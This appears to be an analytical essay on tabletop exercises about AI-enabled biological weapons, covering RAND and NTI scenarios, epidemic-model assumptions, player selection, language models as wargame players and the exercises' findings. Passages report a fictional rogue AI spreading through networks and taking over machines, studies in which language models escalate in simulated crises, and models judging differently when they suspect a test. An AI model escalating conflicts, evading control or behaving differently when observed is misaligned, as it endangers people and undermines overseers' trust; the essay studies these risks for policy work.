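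The race raises questions that the Munich story does not. Should the United States threaten a country that is building such a weapon, and when should it act on the threat? How would it find out who is building one? According to Shenk and colleagues, players' recommendations depended partly on where they set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to go after particular threat actors. If the scenario had involved one apocalyptic group and no hostile state, players would have had little reason to discuss those thresholds. The choice between restricting models and going after actors comes up naturally when many actors want the same capability, since a restriction on models might slow all of them at once, whereas the government would have to pursue each actor separately.

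If the release is an accident, the designer doesn't have to explain why anyone would want to start a pandemic. But the designer still has to explain the race, because states that have just watched a virus spread around the world need a reason to want one like it. Perhaps they expect to develop a vaccine first, or fear that a rival will. Players could reasonably recommend different policies depending on which motive they believe.

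The two scenarios also assume different levels of AI capability. KILL-9 altered a known virus, which fits Kaelber's view that AI tools can help people change existing viruses but cannot invent one from scratch. Whether the other scenario's "AI-generated virus" fits that view depends on what the phrase means. Kaelber also points out that researchers have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, so redesigning a known virus would be a modest step, while creating a wholly new human virus would be a much larger one.

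### What the epidemic model decides

The Munich case counts come from a compartmental model. Deloitte's analysts divided the population into eight groups: people who can catch the virus, those who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, and those who are infectious, paralysed, on a ventilator, vaccinated, recovered or dead. The model then moves people between the groups at set daily rates, separately for each of six world regions.

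At the start, an infectious person infects 0.24 others a day for ten days, or 2.4 in total. This total is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Severance and colleagues based R₀ on real outbreaks of a related natural virus, and the effect of masks and distancing on COVID-19 data. Other inputs come only from the scenario, whose designers chose that a tenth of infected people would become paralysed and that a vaccine would arrive on day 400.

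Precautions begin on day 30 and cut infections by 40%, so each case infects about 1.4 others. That is still more than one, so the epidemic keeps growing, but more slowly. If the designers had assumed a cut of two-thirds, each case would have infected about 0.8 others and the outbreak would have shrunk long before the vaccine arrived. The inputs in the report's appendix include no decisions by the participants, so it seems that nothing they decided in the first turn could have reduced deaths in the third.

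The death toll in the model depends heavily on ventilators. Every paralysed patient without one dies, while 95% of those who get one survive. A tenth of paralysed patients never receive treatment, even when ventilators are available. Deaths therefore come to about 1.5% of all infected people if there are always enough ventilators, and 10% if there are none.

The model has about 658,000 ventilators worldwide. Each patient needs one for 28 days, so one ventilator can treat about 13 people a year, and all of them together can treat about 8.6 million. A tenth of 857 million cases is about 86 million people, or ten times that capacity. By the last turn, about 7% of cases have died, and the toll is still rising.

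Ventilators are also unequally distributed, with about 21 per 100,000 people in the Americas and three in Africa. With the same model, this gap could have been the premise of a different exercise about whether rich countries would lend ventilators to poor ones.

### Ten infections per case, or three

Players normally hear case counts rather than the assumptions behind them, and one assumption can determine what they think is possible. Dark Winter's designers assumed that each smallpox patient would infect about ten others. Published estimates were lower. Later in 2001, Gani and Leach estimated in *Nature* that each patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 others in a population with little immunity.

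The table follows the 50 confirmed and suspected cases in Dark Winter's first briefing through three generations of spread, assuming that all of them are real and nobody intervenes. A generation is one round of patients infecting other people. One column uses ten new infections per case and the other uses three, which is slightly below Gani and Leach's range but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Ten per case | Three per case |
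|---|---|---|
| Starting cases | 50 | 50 |
| First generation | 500 | 150 |
| Second generation | 5,000 | 450 |
| Third generation | 50,000 | 1,350 |
| Total | 55,550 | 2,000 |

This is an illustration. The game's own curve rose faster, partly because many of the people the attackers had infected were not yet ill on the first day.

If ring vaccination takes 200 doses per case, to cover family, colleagues, neighbours and hospital staff, then at three infections per case (the right-hand column) the council uses 400,000 of its 12 million doses by the third generation. It could give the Defense Department the million doses it needs and still have more than 10 million left to calm the governors. At ten infections per case (the left-hand column), it uses 11.1 million doses and no longer has enough for the Defense Department. It would soon be discussing closed borders and forced isolation, as Dark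 Winter's players did.

The higher number also makes every measure look weaker. An epidemic ends only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect ten people, a government must prevent more than 90% of infections, while if each would infect three, it must prevent more than two-thirds. A programme that prevents 80% would end the epidemic at three but not at ten, and players in the game set at ten might well conclude that it was useless.

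Ten new infections per patient may be reasonable for the first generation, when doctors do not recognise the disease and patients sit in crowded waiting rooms. It is harder to defend for several generations in a row, because by then hospitals recognise the disease and frightened people stay at home. A designer who cannot decide which rate to use could run the game at both rates with different groups. RAND's short format would suit this well, because it already runs the same scenario many times. If both groups asked for the same things, the dispute over the rate would matter much less.

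### Leaving out the dangerous detail

A designer can keep dangerous detail out of an exercise like this mainly because none of this arithmetic requires anyone to explain how to make a virus. In a red-team study, participants have to plan the attack, so the organisers end up with plans they must protect. In a cabinet exercise, the release has already happened when play begins. The players need to know how fast people are falling ill, how many die, what treatments exist, and whether somebody made the virus, but not which genes were changed.

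The Munich report mostly follows this approach. Severance and colleagues describe the attackers' three AI tools by general type, without naming a product, and list peaceful uses for each, such as finding drug targets and developing vaccines. They leave out the laboratory steps. They publish every number in the epidemic model, but those numbers describe what the disease does to a population and would not help anyone produce it. But they name the natural virus the group started from, which participants hardly needed in order to discuss access rules. The report describes no procedure for checking the material for hazards.

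Leaving out details can make a scenario less credible. A virologist playing the game may not believe in a pathogen described only by its symptoms, and may spend the session disputing the premise. In RAND's format, players can also question the expert who briefs them, so the designer would have to decide beforehand which questions the expert should decline to answer.

### Possible, plausible and likely

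A scenario can be safe to publish and have consistent arithmetic but still not be worth officials' time. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". Mauroni directs the US Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, according to his War on the Rocks author page, but writes in a personal capacity. Arnold and Mauroni criticize the whole policy debate rather than the RAND or Munich exercises, but both exercises are clear examples of what worries them.

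Hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons get most of the press coverage while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. Officials who focus on what a new technology might one day do could be unprepared for weapons that countries already have.

The argument depends on attention being scarce, and Arnold and Mauroni explain why it has become scarcer. Congress ended an annual report on countering the spread of such weapons in 2013, and the Defense Department closed an advisory committee on the subject in 2019. A conference series that brought technical and policy staff together ended after 2023. They argue that with fewer specialists to object, speculative stories by people from neighbouring fields take over, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They want decision-makers to use more data on current trends.

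The complaint about outsiders applies less to the Munich exercise. Severance had worked on countering weapons of mass destruction at the Defense Department, and her co-author Teran has a doctorate in genetics. The participants included the head of the German military's microbiology institute. But specialists can write extreme scenarios too, so their presence doesn't resolve the worry about priorities.

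Dark Winter lends some support to that worry. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) recounts that the biological attack a few months after the exercise came in letters containing anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. Officials needed to know how to find contaminated mail and whom to treat, and the exercise's questions about ring vaccination or closing state borders were of little use to them.

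A related criticism comes from the study of nuclear war, which is common in scenarios but has not happened in decades of real crises between nuclear states. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, argues that scenario writers concentrate on what nuclear weapons can do and avoid asking seriously what political purpose their use would serve. The biological scenarios have a similar weakness, since their technology may be easier to believe than their motives. Munich supplies a motive, although an unusual one, and Viral Uplift depends on several governments wanting a weapon that could infect their own citizens.

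Designers can reply that a scenario need only be possible, as long as it strains the system enough to expose its faults. An outbreak that the health department can handle never reaches the Principals Committee, and staff at a hospital with spare ventilators learn nothing about rationing them. Girven describes RAND's simulations as a way to "stress-test assumptions" and find blind spots, and neither purpose requires the crisis to be likely.

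I think this is right about the purpose of a stress test, but RAND and NTI claim more than possibility.

According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, the Day After method confronts players with a "plausible crisis". Severance and colleagues report that several Munich participants assumed such an attack was unlikely but still found it realistic. The participants compared KILL-9 with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda's weapons programme at Tarnak Farms in Afghanistan, both serious attempts. These and similar groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or the authorities caught them first. AI might make up for missing expertise, but KILL-9's members already included virologists, so the comparison is better evidence that such groups exist than that AI would enable them to succeed.

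Requiring a scenario to be "possible" can still limit what goes into it. A policy brief from the Stanley Center rejects the idea that the future is unknowable and could hold any surprise. The atomic bomb surprised the public, but physicists already knew the science behind it. By that standard, a designer should be able to point to existing research behind each step in the scenario, and to some evidence that a person or government would want to take it.

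The problem of crowding out remains, but a designer could test for it with little extra effort by having the same group play a second, smaller crisis, such as a failed attack that makes 50 people ill and does not spread. If the players ask for the same capabilities as they did in the pandemic, preparing for the extreme case also prepares them for the likelier one. Different requests would support Arnold and Mauroni's argument about where the money should go.

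## The players, their roles and the course of play

Players in a RAND Day After exercise do no reading beforehand, so most first hear the scenario at the table. They then have two hours to work out what has happened and advise the President.

### Two hours at the table

RAND schedules a run only when it is confident of getting at least ten players from a mix of professional backgrounds. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, which gives them a good excuse to interrupt, put a question to a quiet department, or insist on a decision.

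The expert's first briefing covers what intelligence reports and public sources reveal so far. The facilitator then leads the players through what the government should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might follow from each option. The options are written in advance and presented as the work of the players' staffs. The group ends the turn by making a recommendation to the President.

According to Smith and colleagues, the news in the second turn sometimes moves the crisis in an unexpected direction instead of making it worse. A well-chosen change makes the players' first response less useful. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional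 AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded the model's developer, so it had some leverage over the company, although acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, the players had to deal with an equally capable competing model that had few safety constraints and that anyone could download, so leverage over one company was no longer much use.

After reviewing their first responses, some groups also return to the time before the crisis, which RAND calls "backcasting". Backcasting seems to change what players notice. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's cyberattack scenario, players wanted a way to switch off dangerous machines. Two groups that backcast also discussed what built-in shutdown switches would mean for security and civil rights. A switch inside every robot probably looks useful during an attack, and it is easier to remember in peacetime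 that a hacker or a government could misuse it.

A two-hour game leaves each player little time to speak. If the briefings and questions take half an hour and the look back takes 15 minutes, 12 players share the remaining 75 minutes, or about six minutes each across both turns, which is enough to state a position and defend it once or twice. RAND accepts this limit because a short game with no preparation is easy to repeat with different people, and Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of players for a problem as uncertain as advanced AI. RAND researchers have now run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

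### Light role-play

RAND asks its players for "light roleplay". They represent the interests and responsibilities of their office, but may depart from them and do not have to imitate anyone who has held the post. In Viral Uplift, for example, the Treasury player might ask what closing the borders would do to trade. But she could still support closing them, and she would not have to guess what the current Treasury secretary would say.

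This rule lets a serving civil servant speak freely without seeming to mimic a boss, and lets an analyst play a cabinet member without ever having met one. The results also stay usable after a change of administration. But real cabinet members come to meetings with rivalries and with promises they have made to the President or Congress. Players who leave these out will probably agree sooner than the real committee would. RAND's exercises are therefore better evidence about the problems each office would face than about how a particular administration would handle them.

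RAND asks some groups to speak as themselves and draw on their own experience rather than play the cabinet. The Munich participants also spoke as themselves until the last turn, when they played members of a commission.

### Who sits at the table

The participants in Viral Uplift were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. RAND's breakdown of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, which it held over two months from spring 2025, shows that groups fitting this description can differ greatly.

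| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. The players in run 4 were current and former officials, while run 3 had one government staff member and 11 analysts, most of them junior. Smith and colleagues' breakdown lists no principal in run 3, although they write as if every group included one.

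The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees from several administrations. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, and some were military officers. To find players, RAND began with people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added agencies whose security work AI might affect, and followed up recommendations from invitees and its own AI specialists. RAND wanted a mix of technical and non-technical players, but even the non-technical ones had an interest in AI. A real Principals Committee would include people who have hardly thought about AI, and they might need much of the first meeting to follow the briefing. Robot Insurgency's participants also came from the intelligence agencies and the departments that would handle a cyberattack, such as Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce. A virus scenario would need health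 officials as well.

The Munich players were better known and more international. Severance and colleagues name all 14, along with the two co-chairs, Ernest Moniz of NTI and the former German ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger. The players included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Jane Halton, who chairs an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Judging by the listed affiliations, only the head of the German military's microbiology institute held a government or military post at the time. Two players had close ties to the organiser, NTI. Joan Rohlfing was its former president, and Elizabeth Cameron had led the writing of its report on the 2020 exercise.

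Two others of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA. Severance and colleagues report that several participants praised the DNA synthesis industry as a model of how a technical community can set its own rules, because companies had voluntarily agreed to screen orders and customers. The praise may well be deserved, but the remarks are anonymous, so readers can't tell how much of it came from outside the industry.

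### Does it matter who plays?

Games at RAND in the early 1950s suggest that players' training can affect how they play. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that mathematicians and social scientists there both used games to study nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Their training may not fully explain the difference, since a game built around calculation probably leads players to different choices than one built around discussion.

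The best archival evidence is about more senior people. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined the records of 26 American political-military games held with senior political and military leaders between 1958 and 1972, looking for players' reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, the view that the weapons would not be militarily useful in nine, concern about reputation in eight, and ethics in only three. Pauly also found these leaders much more cautious than undergraduates who had played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

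Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, considers this one of Pauly's two solid findings. He takes it as a warning to researchers who survey the public to learn why leaders have not used nuclear weapons. He is less happy with the rest, because he finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable and most of the scenarios are described in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", which might have resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene. If so, it is no surprise that the players did not use nuclear weapons.

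The complaint about scenarios also weakens the comparison with students, because the leaders' caution is informative only if both groups faced similar temptations. Even if the gap is real, officials may be more cautious because they understand retaliation better, or because they are playing in front of colleagues and, unlike students, have working relationships at stake.

It is unclear how this applies to an engineered virus. Former officials should know what a department can do in a week and who has the authority to order it, but they may know no more about viruses than the players of Dark Winter, who did not understand what a quarantine involved. Young analysts who work on AI might ask better questions about the AI model than former officials would, though their questions about the law might be worse.

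In RAND's runs of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack and whether more attacks would follow, and all four wanted to work with China once they learned that a rogue AI was responsible. Those concerns don't seem to depend much on who is playing. But only two groups discussed the public's reaction, and only one realised that an AI that had spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephones and email everyone planned to use to coordinate.

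Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised each issue, but not which groups. A comparison of run 3, where nearly all the players were analysts, with run 4, where all were from government, would be useful. Any difference could still be due to chance or to the small changes RAND made to the scenario between runs. A War on the Rocks article on the method points out that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, that their mood and energy vary from day to day, and that wargamers rarely have enough runs to average out these effects.

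The type of player varied less in the European sessions, since senior officials filled every seat. Shamir and colleagues report that the same issues dominated the discussion in all three countries. This is encouraging, but the scenario made some of those issues almost unavoidable. If the government in a scenario has funded the company whose model is causing the trouble, ministers in any country will argue about what to do with the company.

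### Prepared options, rank and politeness

The options "from their staffs" save the players from having to invent a policy in a few minutes, but the organisers write them. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the government is considering whether to shut down digital systems to contain the attack. All four groups doubted that the government could manage a shutdown on that scale, and asked how to switch off only the riskiest machines. Smith and colleagues then listed a means of targeted shutdown among the capabilities worth developing. The request was sensible and shows that players do question what they are given, but they were responding to an idea already in the scenario. A group that had received a paper on restoring services quickly might have asked for a different capability.

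Organisers can also settle a question in advance. In a cyber exercise that one of its designers described in The Cipher Brief, teams had only 10 to 20 minutes to prepare advice for a mock president, so the designers stipulated that intelligence agencies were highly confident about who had carried out the attack. This kept the teams on track and led to actionable proposals. It also meant that teams did not have to debate who was responsible, the question that Robot Insurgency's players thought everything else depended on.

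Some players resist strong pressure from a game's designers to choose a particular option. In DETEX, one of the games in Pauly's records, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and as low-risk as possible. Ludvik quotes a participant as saying that the American side never saw how using them would deter another attack. But those players were refusing to do something drastic. Players would probably go along more easily with a prepared option that merely sounds useful, such as a larger monitoring programme, because none of them has to pay for it.

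Games also give players a strong bias toward action that real life does not, according to the War on the Rocks article. In a Day After exercise, the committee must make a recommendation each turn, and people who have given up an afternoon to advise the President may feel silly advising him to wait.

Rank is harder to deal with because the game cannot remove it. In run 2 of Robot Insurgency, three principals and four junior analysts all played cabinet members for two hours. A junior analyst playing the defence secretary could easily hesitate to contradict someone who had attended the real meetings, especially someone who might later be in a position to hire them. Politeness can have a similar effect among equals. Guests who meet at a conference and expect to meet again have little reason to tell each other that an idea is bad. This is a suspicion rather than a finding, but it matters for the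 results because notetakers can only record disagreement that somebody expresses or hints at.

A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor can plausibly reduce deference to senior players by asking each department for its view, starting with the most junior player. The organisers could also borrow Bloomfield's rule from the Cold War games and have people write before they talk. If every player wrote down a private recommendation after the briefing and another at the end of the turn, RAND could see who had changed their mind and whether they had moved towards the most senior person's view. This would take perhaps five minutes. Seating people of similar rank together would avoid part of the problem, but then senior officials wouldn't hear from junior AI specialists.

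### Language models as players

One reason to replace senior officials with AI players is that the officials' time is the scarcest resource in these wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains the appeal for military planners, who could run many more simulations with language models than with people alone. A researcher could, for example, play the same crisis a thousand times with one option removed and see what changed. The results would be informative about governments only if the models behaved like the officials they replaced.

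Early studies of language models as players, now mostly of historical interest, gave mixed results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each played eight nations at once in three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and none showed a significant de-escalation later. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security specialists with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in some of their actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, so models like these would be no use for testing whether it matters who plays.

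In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning based on wargames, three groups of people all outscored three language models. Trained professionals scored 85.7 points and an elite group scored 85.5. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a reasoning score is weak evidence of how someone would behave in a cabinet meeting.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of MBA students in the United States. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Three of the four simulations were about geopolitics (the Arctic, the Middle East, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan), and the fourth was about a wildfire. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options.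 In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

Someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire scenario, on which models and students agreed most, had only one round. But the result is still discouraging for anyone who wants models to play a Day After exercise, where much of the interest is in how people change their advice when the situation changes.

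The people in this comparison were also students. If leaders are more cautious than students, as Pauly found, a model that matched the students perfectly could still be a poor substitute for the Principals Committee.

The models' explanations were nearly all about stability, coordination and reducing risk, and Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning in them. This would be a serious gap in Viral Uplift, where the players have to consider what a hostile government racing to build a weapon might do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), however, where models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, no model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. GPT-5.2's median peak on the study's escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Small choices about the format may therefore determine whether a model appears conciliatory or aggressive.

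*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, the country that RAND's players advise. A model might well also mistake a wargame for a test, and the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that this could change its judgments.

Experiments that place language models in simulated nuclear crises have produced alarming headlines, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. But if the purpose of Viral Uplift is to learn what officials would find confusing and what they would ask for, even a calmer model could only guess at what the researchers want to observe. Models might be more useful for testing a draft scenario before the officials arrive, since they wouldn't need to behave like officials to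 do that. A designer could have them play through it a few hundred times to find a briefing that gives away the answer, or an obvious course of action that nobody has written up.

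## What the AI-biology exercises found, and how firmly

Each run of Viral Uplift gave RAND two recommendations to an imaginary President and a set of notes. The notes are probably more useful because they record what the players found hard to judge and what they wished the government had, whereas the recommendations address a crisis that is unlikely to happen in quite that form.

### From notes to findings

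In their report on the Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues explain how RAND turns notes into findings. A dedicated notetaker listens for key issues (the judgments that the group's decisions depend on), capabilities (what players want the government to be able to do) and playbooks (response plans that somebody should write and test in advance). The notetaker also records needs that the players only imply, such as a way to find out whether more attacks are coming if they keep asking about it. RAND analysts who watched the runs then review the notes, compare the runs and decide which issues mattered most. Shenk and colleagues sort the results of Viral Uplift under the same three headings.

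In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed what ordinary people should do about robots that a rogue AI might take over. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. They never agreed. From this discussion, Smith and colleagues derived a key issue (how the public would respond), a need to track the public's mood, and a playbook for public messaging. That is a fair reading, since the government would have to explain any policy it chose, but the list of playbooks alone doesn't show that the players disagreed about what the message should be.

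The headings also affect what the analysts can find. Notetakers who listen for missing capabilities will nearly always hear some, but they would have little to write down from a group that thought the government already had what it needed. When players only imply a need, analysts have to infer it and may reach different conclusions. One might conclude from the worry about further attacks that the government needs faster software analysis, and another that it needs more spies. RAND could measure this by having two analysts sort the same notes separately and counting how often they agree, but Smith and colleagues do not describe doing this.

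Words like "many" also obscure how often a point came up across runs. Smith and colleagues write in their opening summary that many participants thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems, but in their detailed account, backup systems came up in all four runs and secure communications in only one.

### Viral Uplift: four judgments

Shenk and colleagues report that players' views of the threat, and the policies they recommended, "consistently hinged" on their judgments about four issues. "Consistently" may not mean that all ten groups raised all four. Smith and colleagues introduce their own list with almost the same sentence, yet only half of their groups discussed one item on it, the public's response.

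Players may see AI as a force multiplier, which makes people better at something they could already attempt, or as a game changer, which makes a new kind of attack possible. Those who hold the first view can mostly ask for more of what exists, such as larger vaccine stockpiles and more laboratory inspections, while those who hold the second may want new institutions. The published evidence on how much AI helps attackers doesn't settle which view is right, so a real committee would have to act while its members still disagreed.

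Whether AI is called a force multiplier or a new weapon may matter less than it seems to. Severance and colleagues report that the Munich discussion treated AI as a force multiplier, but one that traditional security arrangements are not prepared to handle. A large enough multiplier overwhelms existing defences just as a new weapon would. An official might learn more by asking which defence would fail first.

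**Should the government restrict AI models or pursue particular actors?** Restricting a model works even against unidentified attackers, but it burdens legitimate users and doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Pursuing particular actors doesn't burden other scientists, but the government has to know who the actors are.

The answer probably depends on the actor. One Munich participant argued that states usually have the expertise to make biological weapons and so need AI less. If that is right, restrictions on models would do little to slow the governments in Viral Uplift's arms race and matter mainly for the smaller groups in it. Players could recommend both policies and still disagree about which deserves more money and attention.

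**Where are the thresholds for escalation and deterrence?** To deter a rival, the United States has to decide what the rival must not do and how it would respond. It could respond to an engineered virus when the rival's scientists design it on a computer, when they make it in a laboratory, or when people fall ill. Responding at the design stage might mean punishing a vaccine programme by mistake, because much of the work looks the same. Once people fall ill, it is too late to prevent an outbreak. Some thresholds are also useless because nobody outside the laboratory could tell that the rival had crossed them.

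**How much scientific and commercial progress should the country give up for security?** Almost any restriction raises this question, since a drug developer and a weapon maker may want the same tool. In a pandemic, a restriction could do harm within the same crisis by slowing the search for a vaccine. Customers might also move to a foreign model with fewer limits.

These four issues may be only one or two. A player who thinks AI greatly helps attackers will probably also want to restrict models, accept more harm to science and act earlier against a rival. If players split the same way on all four issues, the government could make progress on all of them by finding out how much AI helps an attacker. Otherwise, it would need to study each one separately. RAND could check its notes for this pattern if the notetakers recorded who said what.

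### What the players asked for

The Viral Uplift players' highest-priority need was better early warning and biological surveillance, which means looking systematically for signs of disease, for example by testing wastewater or sequencing patient samples. The proposed capabilities also included proliferation monitoring (tracking who is trying to get biological weapons) and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Counterintelligence could help keep rivals from stealing a dangerous virus design or the AI model that produced it.

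Surveillance may have come first because it is useful whoever is right about the four issues. An outbreak has to be found early whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer, and whether the virus came from a state, a terrorist or an accident. The players in Robot Insurgency didn't know who had attacked, so they favoured similar options that would help in any case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses.

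But anyone would expect this ranking from people who have just heard that a virus has spread around the world. A group that could fund either a surveillance network or spare vaccine factories, but not both, might rank them differently. Surveillance also does little to stop the race for new weapons, which is half of the crisis.

Shenk and colleagues also suggest playbooks for using the new capabilities to address the four issues. An alarm is of little use if nobody knows who may act on it. If wastewater from an airport contains an unknown virus, for example, someone needs the authority to stop flights before laboratory results are certain.

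Robot Insurgency's five playbooks illustrate how little detail such proposals contain. They cover public messaging, diplomatic channels for international cooperation, the targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued AI research during a cyberattack, and rules of engagement for new kinds of threat, but they are mostly titles for plans that somebody still has to write. RAND intends to give some future players finished drafts and ask them to find faults. That should be a better test, because people can more easily say why a particular plan would fail than describe a good one from scratch after two hours of play.

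### Munich: six findings

Severance and colleagues draw six findings from the Munich exercise:

1. The scenario is plausible and serious enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is lowering the barriers to making biological weapons and raising the amount of harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements cannot deal with the threat, but there are many points at which someone could intervene.
4. Developers of biological AI models can lead in making the models safer.
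5. Governments and experts need an official international forum on the risks.
6. Safeguards must not put undue limits on beneficial science.

Participants agreed that only technically sophisticated people could today make a virus like the one in the scenario. They expected this to change as chatbots, design tools and automated laboratories are combined. Some imagined a user who describes a goal in ordinary language to a chatbot, which then directs the design tools and laboratory robots with little human involvement. Others answered that an attacker would still need equipment, ingredients and tacit knowledge.

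One participant thought AI might help terrorists more with attack and governments more with defence. Terrorists lack expertise that AI can supply, while a capable state already has it and gains more from faster vaccines and better surveillance. The scenario gives some reason to doubt that these defensive gains would be enough, because the vaccine still arrives too late for 60 million people even though AI speeds up work on it.

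No participant wanted to "wait and see". Participants suggested watching scientific supply chains, financial transactions and digital communications for signs of a weapons project. They thought the step from a digital design to a physical virus was a particularly good point to intervene, because an attacker then has to buy DNA, equipment and ingredients. They also worried that attackers could use AI to get past the software that screens DNA orders, and that many suppliers can't afford to detect this.

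Participants had little interest in new international regimes, but they also thought that the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, lack the expertise and speed to keep up with AI. That leaves few options: improving the existing bodies, borrowing ideas from faster-moving fields such as banking and cybersecurity, and letting developers write many of the rules themselves. One participant suggested learning from how regulators track cryptocurrency.

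### How the Munich options fared

The most specific results come from the last turn, when the participants judged six ways to prevent misuse of biological design tools.

| Option | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| Access only for legitimate users | Most promising. Moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to slow science if done well. |
| Incentives | Supported, especially within one country. Funders could make safety a condition of research grants. |
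| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness and medium feasibility. One participant said that current screening tools "aren't very good". |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but perhaps no obstacle to a determined attacker. |
| Penalties | Sharply divided. Some valued them as a deterrent, while others doubted that countries could agree on enforcement. |
| Controls on training data | Least support. Low feasibility and possible harm to research. Most wanted to reject them or explore them only in limited cases. |

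Managed access drew support, and it addresses the strongest objection to restricting academic tools, which is that scientists share them openly partly so that others can use, check and maintain them. Verifying users could keep many of those benefits, provided that it didn't shut out researchers from poorer countries or less famous universities, a concern several participants raised.

I would put less weight on the rejection of data controls. Participants pointed out that huge amounts of biological data are already public, so it is too late to restrict them. But Severance and colleagues define the option as covering only data that is not yet public or that researchers will produce in the future, and they report little discussion of either. If the participants had seen that definition, they mostly rejected a different and weaker proposal. Another group would have to consider the actual proposal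 to find out whether it should also be rejected.

### What NTI recommended

Severance and colleagues made four recommendations, which the participants do not necessarily endorse. They say governments, industry and philanthropists should fund research on safeguards, and governments should set up AI safety and security institutes whose work includes biology. They also say international partners should use a global platform to develop and spread good practice, and scientists and security agencies should use AI for defence, including for faster vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks.

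Some of these recommendations follow from the discussion more closely than others. The defensive uses of AI came up repeatedly. Managed access appears as a subject for research alongside less popular measures, which is more cautious than the participants' favourable ratings would suggest. The national institutes may be a good idea, but the account of the discussion doesn't mention them, so the exercise provides little evidence for them.

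The global platform has a clearer origin, since participants wanted somewhere to discuss risks and agree on red lines, meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger action. Severance and colleagues give the example of the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself had set up. Organisations that have worked on a problem for years often build something useful for it, but the exercise didn't compare NTI's forum with any other, so it can't show that this forum is the right choice.

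In their online summary, Severance and colleagues name one key takeaway, that misuse of these capabilities is a plausible near-term risk. The exercise is weak evidence for this. Its designers chose a scenario they considered plausible, and 14 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields, agreed. The experts' opinion has some value, but they could have given it after just reading the scenario.

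### Where the exercises agree

Both exercises found that present defences are inadequate, that governments should watch for weapons projects, and that safeguards could damage useful science. The Munich participants' interest in supply chains and financial transactions fits with the RAND players' request for proliferation monitoring. Both groups also valued early detection of outbreaks, although the Munich participants discussed it mainly as something AI could improve.

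A third, earlier exercise led to similar conclusions. FP Analytics (2024), the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, reported on a simulation held alongside the Munich Security Conference in which 24 leaders considered an AI-engineered pathogen that spreads around the world. Its report called for more investment, regulation and cooperation across sectors. This adds only limited support, because the organisers had asked participants to look for ways to reduce the world's vulnerability, and FP Analytics combined their ideas with its own research.

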